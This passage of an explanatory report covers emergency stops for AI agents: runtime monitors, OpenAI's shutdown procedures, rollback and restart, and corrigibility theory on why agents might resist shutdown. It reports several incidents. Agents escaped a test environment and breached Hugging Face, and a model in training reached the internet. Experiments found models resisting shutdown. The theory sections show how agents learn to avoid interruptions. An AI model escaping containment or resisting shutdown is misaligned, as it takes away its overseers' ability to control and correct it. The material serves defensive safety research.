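rises, then violation        0.13 x 0.07 = 0.009
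total                                     0.235
```

The average chance of a violation within five steps was 46%, but it varied widely by type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, whereas in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5% from any level. The monitor therefore uses separate probabilities for each type of task and intervenes when the chance of a violation exceeds a threshold. It can block the action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or pause for a person's approval.

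The researchers ran Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs. They estimated the probabilities from 285 of them and tested the monitor on the other 72. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

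These results look less impressive once violations are broken down by type of task. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A crude rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling run before it started would have caught 97% of all violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. The monitor was about as accurate, so the test offers little evidence that tracking an agent's steps helps to identify which runs will go wrong. Tracking may still help to decide when to intervene.

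The definition of a violation is also broad. The monitor cannot read the contents of emails, so it counts any email sent after the agent reads sensitive data as a violation, even if the agent removed the data first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate and that simulated tasks may not represent real use.

About half of the test runs ended in a violation, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. With a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, a million mostly harmless sessions a day would produce about 118,000 false alarms. An alarm from such a monitor could justify a warning or a short delay, but hardly a shutdown.

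### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident, partly because staff had seen a warning and let the activity continue. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool detected agents probing the company's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the probing to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

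The new procedure makes stopping the default in the most serious cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a monitor with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) it generates. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool calls and full sequence of actions. The monitor uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

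OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas a rule requiring proof of danger would let the agents carry on. But the agents can keep working while the teams investigate. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before anyone orders a pause, not counting the time before the monitor detected the problem. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would remove up to half an hour of possible harm, but it would interrupt more harmless work.

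OpenAI's technical report says the company is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes autonomous shutdown for severe issues as a goal within a plan for graded responses. In early September, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had told two members of Congress it was building automated shutdown, but that people were still part of the process.

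OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitor. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI had already used its findings from the investigation to improve its detection of similar behaviour.

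The monitor also caught a real breach in September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Detecting a breach and deciding quickly are of limited use if the stop doesn't work.

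In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. Every research job has an ID, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a monitoring system can itself order a job to stop, and model output then ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request.

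Control Room also works like a dead man's switch. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops if the system itself goes down. The system brings OpenAI closer to autonomous shutdown by letting a monitor order a stop and by limiting how long the stop takes to carry out. The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to intervene, so they do not include the time spent detecting a problem or deciding what to do.

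### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger is most valuable when harm accumulates quickly. SafetyDrift gives an average warning of 3.7 steps, which would be 37 seconds if each step took ten seconds. That is enough time for a program to pause the agent, but not for an employee who needs three minutes to understand the case.

Automatic triggers also don't depend on anyone being willing to interrupt the work, so a fixed limit applies the same way at any hour, including during a product launch. People hesitate to stop things, as the riders at Davis station did, and an engineer may find it hard to halt an expensive evaluation over an ambiguous alarm.

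However, an automatic trigger also makes mistakes quickly and repeatedly. During the kettle recall, it might pause all 200 agents within minutes, just when thousands of customers need help. Attackers could also exploit it by flooding the agents with suspicious-looking messages until the agents stop serving anyone. People are better at recognising such situations because they can use information the monitor doesn't have, such as the recall notice.

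The retailer could let software pause an agent immediately and leave people to decide whether to resume or terminate it. The agent wouldn't pay refunds while they decide, so the time they take wouldn't add to the harm.

In the refund example, the automatic limit is worthwhile unless false alarms are very common. It saves $10,140 per faulty agent compared with waiting for the accounts team, enough to cover about 2,000 needless suspensions if each costs $5. An automatic limit would be harder to justify for an agent that controls a customer's medical deliveries, because even a short pause could be dangerous.

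Staff still need their own stop button. An employee who hears from a customer that an agent has been giving out other people's addresses should be able to suspend it at once, even if every score on the monitoring screen is normal.

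## Leaving work in a safe state and restarting

An abrupt stop can cause its own problems. Suppose an employee kills one of the retailer's agents while it is handling a return. The agent's lock on the order remains, so nobody else can change it. The warehouse's software is still waiting for the agent to confirm the return. The customer has an email promising a new lamp by Friday, but no employee knows about the promise. The agent did not stop in a safe state, meaning one where a stopped system causes no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done.

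The railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, which Perez recounts, shows how much this can matter. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with new rules for securing stopped trains.

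An agent may also be maintaining something that lapses when it stops. If it renews a reservation for a lamp at a warehouse every hour, killing the agent lets the warehouse sell the lamp to someone else.

### How a process plant shuts down

In a refinery or chemical plant, the automatic shutdown valves and the sensors and controllers that operate them form a safety instrumented system, covered by the standard IEC 61511. The system brings the plant to a safe state that the operators have defined in advance.

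The order of the shutdown steps depends on the hazards the plant has to control. In a reactor that gives off heat, the system might close the feed valve first and keep the cooling water running until the reaction has died down. Cutting all the power at once could stop the cooling too, and the reactor might overheat.

Automatic shutdown is one of several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms before it acts, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if it fails. Engineers commonly design the shutdown system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, although Perez notes that this is industry practice and not a requirement of IEC 61511.

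The shutdown system also needs protection. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The retailer can follow a similar order. Blocking new cases corresponds to closing the feed valve. Checking payments and writing logs correspond to the cooling, so they should continue until staff know what happened to every pending refund. The control plane can do both with its own read-only credential. A suspect agent then doesn't have to keep its access in the meantime, which avoids the main drawback of a category 1 stop.

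Somebody also has to write down the safe state for each type of task. A refund is in a safe state when the customer has received the money either once or not at all, and the accounts show which. Some tasks need a substitute service too. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants would need days to recover after the agent stopped, so people would need water from somewhere else.

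### Undoing a half-finished refund

The simplest way to recover from a bad stop is rollback, which means returning the system to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. This is different from the tool-call checkpoint that screens an agent's requests. Databases offer a stricter version, the transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The changes become permanent only when the program commits them.

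A database transaction can't cover a whole refund, because the payment service and the customer's inbox are outside the retailer's database. The transaction may also have to keep records locked until it ends, which is a problem if a model spends ten minutes on the case. The saga pattern divides a long process into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If the process fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, traces the pattern to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987).

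Suppose an agent refunds $240 for a lamp in four steps, and an employee stops it after the third.

| Step | Position when the agent stops | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lock the order and mark it "refund in progress" | Done | Undo it by restoring the old status and releasing the lock |
| 2. Pay the customer $240 | Done | Offset it by recovering the money, if the customer or the payment service cooperates |
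| 3. Email the customer to confirm the refund | Done | Neither undo nor offset it, only send a correction |
| 4. Record the refund in the accounts and release the order | Not started | Complete it, or leave it undone |

The money has gone, but the accounts show no refund. What staff should do next depends on whether the refund was right:

```
refund was right:   record it -> release the order
refund was wrong:   send a correction -> recover the $240
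                    -> restore the order and release it
```

If the refund was right, finishing the last step is much easier than reversing the first three. If it was wrong, undoing the steps in reverse order lets the customer hear about the mistake before the retailer tries to take the money back. It also keeps the order locked until the end, so no other agent can refund it again.

The faulty agent shouldn't run these steps itself, and the stop may have revoked the credentials it would need. Staff or the control plane therefore need separate credentials for recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found no work that measured how well systems reverse an agent's external actions once its authority has lapsed.

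Recovery becomes harder when several agents work on the same records. Suppose the refund agent also put the lamp back in stock, and a second agent sold it to somebody else. Cancelling the return would leave the second customer without a lamp. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists such overlaps as an open problem for rollback. It proposes that operators classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and require agents to get explicit authorisation for the last kind. The retailer's confirmation email would need authorisation, which seems excessive for a routine message but sensible for one that promises money.

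### Systems that give agents an undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and then having people check the results. It argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to judge code or a proposed action. This approach works only if people can reverse a bad outcome, so the GoEX software pairs each action with an undo action.

For databases, GoEX can hold a transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. For files, it can use Git, a program that keeps earlier versions. Both methods restore the earlier state reliably but take extra computing resources. Alternatively, a language model can write the undo action, which GoEX then tests on a simplified copy of the database or a copy of the files. For calls to outside services, GoEX records whether each undo worked, so the model should be wrong about a given call at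 most once, though even one mistake may be unacceptable if the call pays a supplier.

When an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX instead limits the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues described the design but reported no experiments on how often its undo actions succeeded.

An outside service can usually provide a more reliable way to reverse its actions than a model can. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services supply an undo routine with each call and state any limits on it, such as a deadline. Some services might reverse an action but not its cost. When one service calls another, the deadline for undoing both actions is the earlier of the two.

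These deadlines also affect how quickly a trigger needs to act. Suppose the payment service lets the retailer cancel a refund within 30 minutes of issuing it. The automatic limit described earlier pauses an agent after about five minutes, which leaves time to cancel all of its wrong refunds. The accounts team needs 60 minutes just to notice the problem, and by then half of the wrong refunds are too old to cancel.

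Later systems borrow more directly from databases. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) prepares compensating actions when it plans a task, and STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. The newest action comes off the stack first, which gives the reverse order that a saga needs. Google Cloud has also reported "agent undo stacks".

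*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes recovery software that first retries a failed action if the error looks temporary, then prompts the model for an alternative, and only then compensates for the completed actions. Afterwards it gives the model a report so that the model can make a new plan. This sequence is useful when a hotel's website is down, but during an emergency stop the retries and alternatives could issue more wrong refunds, and the new plan would set the agent working again. Recovery software therefore needs an emergency setting that lets the operator go straight to compensation and end the process there.

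### Holding actions back until the end

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox, where they can still be cancelled. At the end, the software checks the combined result, then either makes the changes permanent and sends what is in the outbox or discards everything.

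The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the harm was hard to see in any single tool call. In one, an agent summarised a log containing a secret key and prepared to post the summary in a chat channel. Without protection, the harmful action went through in all 45. Controls modelled on existing defences blocked 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon blocked all 45, but the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

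In tests on five scripted failures, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on whether work could resume afterwards succeeded. Rollback therefore adds almost no time to a stop, but it undoes only local changes. Once Cordon has released an email, it can only record the release and leave the consequences to a compensating action.

Cordon's rules for recovering from a crash would also suit an emergency stop, because both can interrupt a task at any point.

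| Where the task stopped | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Ready to run, with no record that anything ran | Cancels the task |
| Partway through running commands | Refers the task to a person |
| During the final check | Repeats the check |
| After the check, while making changes permanent | Finishes if the files still match the plan, otherwise rolls back |
| After sending an outside request, with the result unknown | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

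To avoid duplicates, Cordon attaches an idempotency key to each outgoing request. The key is a unique label that lets the software, or a receiving service that supports such keys, recognise a repeat. If the lamp refund had such a key, a second agent could send the same request after a stop and the payment service would still pay only once.

An outbox doesn't suit every task. An agent can't tell a customer that a payment succeeded while the payment is still waiting in the outbox. The retailer would have to split the case into two transactions, and a stop between them would again leave the work half done. Holding everything back also makes customers wait, so the retailer might hold back only large refunds and messages that make promises.

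Few systems offer even basic rollback. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded, or about 6%. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* considers rollback the area where current software falls furthest short of its design. General workflow programs such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda support sagas, so the retailer could use one to run refunds and let the agent only start the process.

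### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need to know what the agent did and why, but the fastest ways of stopping it can destroy that information. For example, killing the program may erase the corrupted instruction in its memory that caused the fault. But if copying the memory first takes two minutes, and the agent keeps issuing two wrong $60 refunds a minute, the delay costs $240, or $48,000 if 200 agents have the same fault.

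The retailer can avoid most of this conflict by blocking the agent's tool calls and freezing its program, then copying the memory before terminating the agent. If the agent controls its own computer and may be deleting records, it is better to cut the power and lose the memory. Logs that the agent has already sent to another computer will survive.

Rollback can destroy evidence as well. Restoring an order's old status overwrites the incorrect status, and discarding an agent's private copy of the files removes the changes an investigator would want to see. Staff should save the incorrect status and the changed files before they repair anything. Cordon records how each result led to later actions, but not the model's explanations, so the retailer would also have to keep the transcript.

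Besides the transcript and logs, investigators need the agent's memory and the exact versions of the model, the agent program and its rules. The versions matter because a provider may replace a rented model before investigators can reproduce the fault. A record of the stop, with the time of each step, would show which refunds went through after the order to stop. These files will contain customers' data and perhaps working credentials, so few people should have access to them.

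### Conditions for restarting

Aviation has the most developed procedure for returning a stopped system to service. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The return also required new pilot training. Perez describes the sequence as detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return.

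In both that order and the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 over battery fires, regulators wanted proof that the risk was gone before allowing a return. They did not set a date or require a finished accident investigation. This approach is useful for AI agents because engineers may never be able to explain fully why a model produced a particular output, but they could still show that a checkpoint now blocks the wrong refunds, regardless of the model's output.

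Engineers should still look for the cause first. Knight Capital's staff guessed wrongly about the cause and spread the fault to seven more servers. The retailer's engineers have found the cause when they can reproduce the wrong refunds from the saved evidence. To test the fix, they should rerun those cases along with a large sample of ordinary ones, and check that the wrong refunds are gone and no new errors have appeared.

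A limited return comes next. It resembles the trial calls of a half-open circuit breaker, except that people decide when to move on. The retailer could restart ten agents, which at four refunds an hour each would make 40 an hour. If 1% of refunds were still wrong, the chance of seeing 300 correct ones in a row would be about 5%:

```
0.99^300 = 0.049
300 refunds / 40 an hour = 7.5 hours
```

At three minutes each, staff would need 15 hours to check all 300 refunds. To rule out a fault that affects one refund in a thousand to the same standard, they would have to check about 3,000 refunds and find no errors, which would take 150 hours. It would be more practical to expand the restart to 50 agents at that point and rely on automatic checks, such as whether each refund matches a complaint, with a low limit on refunds above $100. Anthropic also restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model in stages.

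Restarting can cause problems even if the fix works. After a four-hour stop, 200 agents would have about 3,200 refunds waiting. If the agents processed these all at once, they would trip the automatic limit of ten refunds in ten minutes and stop again. Their records would also be four hours old, and employees would already have helped some of the customers. Each agent should reread the order before it continues, and the retailer should release the backlog gradually.

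AI laws and standards contain little on leaving work in a safe state or restarting it. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. The table covers some of the instruments that come closest, along with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026.

| Instrument | Safe state or rollback | Evidence to keep when stopping | Conditions for restart |
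|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must be able to halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define | Not specified | Not specified |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | Providers must set security requirements in advance for ending a service | Relevant records, after a major security threat | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Suggests a rollback plan | Not specified | Not specified |
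| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) | Requires a rollback plan and the time it takes to reach all users | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Lists a switch to a backup or an earlier version as a possible requirement | Model weights and telemetry | Not specified |

Version 1.5 of the AI risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, also contains a rollback requirement. Returning to an earlier version of the system can restore service quickly, but only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

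Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop AI systems should state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them. Orders would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were necessary. Expiry protects a company from a stop that nobody remembers to lift, but it could let a dangerous agent restart if the authority missed the deadline. For its own stops, the retailer could set a date to review the decision and keep the agents suspended until a named person approves the restart.

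## Whether an agent will comply with a stop

The retailer's stop controls block tool calls, revoke credentials and freeze programs, so they work regardless of what text the model produces. An operator could also tell the agent to stop. If the agent cooperates, this can be the most orderly way to stop it, because it can finish its current refund, list its open cases and end its sub-agents' work before shutting down.

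Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the original definition, proposed by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and as it changes, it preserves the programmers' ability to stop it.

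Most of the theory describes agents in terms of goals and preferences. An agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first when it can get either, whether or not it has feelings about them.

### The off-switch game

An agent that pursues almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would leave its off switch enabled.

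In the model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for this person, but it is unsure of the action's value to her, U. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose the person knows U and makes no mistakes. She allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so the result is always the larger of U and 0. The robot's three options then have these expected values:

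```
act immediately       E[U]
switch itself off     0
defer to the person   E[max(U, 0)]
```

The larger of U and 0 is always at least as large as both. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of acting and the value of switching off, so deferring is never the worse choice. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

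```
act      0.6 x 10 + 0.4 x (-10) = 2
defer    0.6 x 10 + 0.4 x 0     = 6
```

The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the person prevents by blocking the bad action. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way U turns out, deferring loses some of that advantage:

```
defer    0.6 x (1 - e) x 10 - 0.4 x e x 10 = 6 - 10e
```

If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring to them is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above 40% the robot does better to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

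Real reviewers often err mainly in one direction. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer like that approved every good action, deferring would be worth about 2.5 in this example, barely more than acting. If the reviewer approved everything, deferring would be worth exactly as much as acting.

The robot's incentive to defer depends on its own uncertainty as much as on the person's judgement. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the person's error rate, so even a tiny error rate makes deferring worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to defer disappears as the robot becomes certain. A robot that grows confident about what its owner wants will therefore defer only if it believes she makes no mistakes.

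The robot must also treat the off switch as evidence about U. If it treats a shutdown as random, like a lightning strike with a 50% chance, waiting only halves the value of acting, from 2 to 1.

Later work generalizes the model and gets more complicated results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. Giving either one more information can make the robot defer more or less, so giving the person a better monitoring screen doesn't guarantee that the agent will defer more.

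The way developers collect data can also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses an online retailer's refund decisions as an example. A trainer who can't say whether it is better to refund a customer immediately or ask for the product back may pick one on Monday and the other on Friday. A system that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as a mistake and lower its estimate of her judgement, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want training data to record when a person finds two options incomparable.

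The game is a guide for designers, but it predicts little about how current products behave. The retailer's agents were not built to estimate how much each action is worth to their supervisor, or to treat a stop as evidence about that value.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

Even an agent with a sensible goal can learn that interruptions are bad for it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In their example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them in the warehouse. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody intended the interruptions to teach it that.

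In a smaller example from the same paper, an agent can take one of two routes. The first gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step, but passes through a place where staff sometimes force the agent to take an action that gives no reward. The agent values each reward half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

```
0.9 route                                1.8
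1.0 route, never interrupted             2.0
1.0 route, interrupted half the time     less than 1.75
```

An agent that counts the interruptions as part of its task will choose the 0.9 route, where nobody ever interrupts it.

Whether an agent learns this depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

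```
Q-learning   reward + 0.5 x value of the best next action
Sarsa        reward + 0.5 x value of the next action actually taken
```

Suppose the agent takes the 1.0 route and staff interrupt it at the next step. The best next action is worth 2, and the forced one is worth 1. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as if nobody had interrupted. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If staff interrupt half the time, Sarsa's average target is 1.75, which is below the other route's 1.8, so the Sarsa agent learns to avoid the route where staff can interrupt it.

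Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up behaving as if it had never been interrupted, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. Sarsa needs one small change to do the same. After an interruption, it has to calculate its target with an action it might have chosen itself, instead of the one staff forced on it.

The proof requires the agent to sometimes ignore the button during learning, because if a stop always worked, the agent might never explore some situations enough to learn their value. The chance of ignoring it has to fall towards zero, but it may fall slowly. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. Smaller constants reduce this rate, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule would work.

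A button that sometimes fails by design can't serve as an emergency stop, which always has to work. Developers can avoid this conflict by finishing training before they add interruptions, but the conflict remains for agents that keep learning while they work.

The result is also hard to apply to language models, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper on small test environments, lists them with Sarsa as not safely interruptible unless modified. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all methods of this general kind have an easy fix. A language model may also get around a stop because its instructions emphasise finishing the task, even if nobody interrupted it in training.

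Interruptions are harder to separate from the task when several agents learn at the same time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines this case. For example, if two warehouse robots use the same doorway and staff stop the first robot there, the second has to wait, and its reward falls. Q-learning keeps the first robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the second learns only that the doorway is slow and may start to avoid it.

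### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks what kinds of agents would interfere with a shutdown button. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often fail to meet these requirements.

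The First Theorem connects preferences to actions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Suppose also that running on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4:

```
prevent   0.1 x 4 + 0.9 x 10 = 9.4
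leave     0.5 x 4 + 0.5 x 10 = 7.0
cause     0.9 x 4 + 0.1 x 10 = 4.6
```

This agent will try to prevent the stop button from being pressed. If it valued shutting down more than continuing to run, it would try to get the button pressed. The theorem requires only a preference one way or the other, not numerical values.

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers finding more of them. It can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. For each short run, there can be at most one long run that the agent likes equally well, so it has a preference in at least 30 of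 the 36 pairs. Each of these preferences would give it a reason to influence when it shuts down.

The Third Theorem addresses the hope that an agent will find interfering with the button too much trouble. Suppose the agent prefers finding five facts today and four tomorrow to finding six today and two tomorrow, and prefers the latter to finding six today and then shutting down. It then prefers the first option to the last, so it will give up a fact today if that keeps the button unpressed tomorrow. Thornley shows that more patient agents will give up more to keep it unpressed, which is a problem because long tasks require patience.

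A designer can avoid the theorems' conclusions only by building an agent that violates at least one of their conditions. The table lists the main conditions in plain terms, with Thornley's view of the prospects for violating each one.

| Condition | Meaning | Prospects for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | Poor, because such an agent would hardly be useful |
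| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome | Poor, because even minimally sensible choices require this |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | Unclear how breaking it would help |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it | Unclear how breaking it would help |
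| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Some promise, but known designs still have faults |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It judges only the results, not whether it interfered with the button | A natural candidate, but hard to train reliably |
| Completeness | It can rank any two options or treat them as equal | Thornley's own line of research |

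Developers could try to solve this by training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley worries that they couldn't be confident the dislike was strong and general enough to cover every way of interfering, since they can't yet explain or predict much of what AI systems do.

Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog prefers to eat what it finds in the street, but prefers to drop the food once he tells it to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might change its choice when a person asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that something is wrong.

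Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 but has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of continuing is about 9, so the agent continues. If an urgent request to stop raises the agent's estimate of that probability to 5%, the expected value falls to about −40, and shutting down, which is worth 0, becomes the better choice. Like the off-switch game, which uses the same reasoning, this works only if the agent cares about the harm to people and believes that the request is informative.

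Thorstad replies that imperfect agents are a long way from agents that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair point about catastrophes, the subject of his paper, but it is less reassuring for the retailer. The retailer's faulty agent may have a record showing that each $240 refund is correct, and an order to stop gives the agent little reason to expect a disaster.

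### Agents with no preference about run length

Thornley's preferred solution is an agent with incomplete preferences. It would prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths, however many facts each contained. It would then have no reason to prolong or shorten its run. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to have this kind of preference on a grid where they collected coins. The agents learned to choose short and long runs almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

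Thorstad objects that the neutral agent collects fewer coins on average than an ordinary one. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long run. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets two, while the neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still chooses it only half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent can expect to collect.

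Whether this loss of performance matters depends on the job. The retailer wouldn't want an agent to end half its conversations early because it had no preference between short and long runs. A company might accept some loss in an agent with access to a power grid, where interference with a stop could do far more harm.

### Ranking the stop command above everything else

Another way to protect a stop is to give it absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues show that an agent may disobey if a designer simply adds the value of obeying a stop to the value of the task. Suppose obeying is worth 100 points and each completed refund is worth 1. An agent that expects to complete 101 more refunds by disobeying will then favor doing so. A larger bonus for obeying can still be outweighed by a larger task.

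They propose a lexicographic ranking instead, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command, and considers the task only if the options tie:

```
obey the stop, complete 0 refunds
    ranks above
disobey the stop, complete 1,000,000 refunds
```

If an agent ranks obeying a command above any amount of work on its task, mathematicians call its preferences non-Archimedean, because obeying is in effect infinitely more valuable than the task. The agent ranks shutting down first if the person has said "shut down" and staying on first if the person has said "don't shut down", so it gains nothing by provoking a stop.

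This ranking is difficult to build into a real agent because, as Benavoli and colleagues admit, it is hard to learn from preference data, which developers commonly use to train language models. If trainers always choose the obedient answer, their choices are consistent with an absolute priority on obedience, but also with a 10,000-point bonus for obedience that a large enough task reward could outweigh.

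Written instructions don't guarantee that an agent will comply with a stop either. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, could rank strictly above what a user types. But they also report an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

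An absolute priority can also decide choices that have little to do with stopping. If sending an email slightly reduces the chance that a later stop command will arrive, an agent following the priority must not send it, however useful the email is. Designers would have to limit the absolute priority to clear cases, such as a command that has already arrived.

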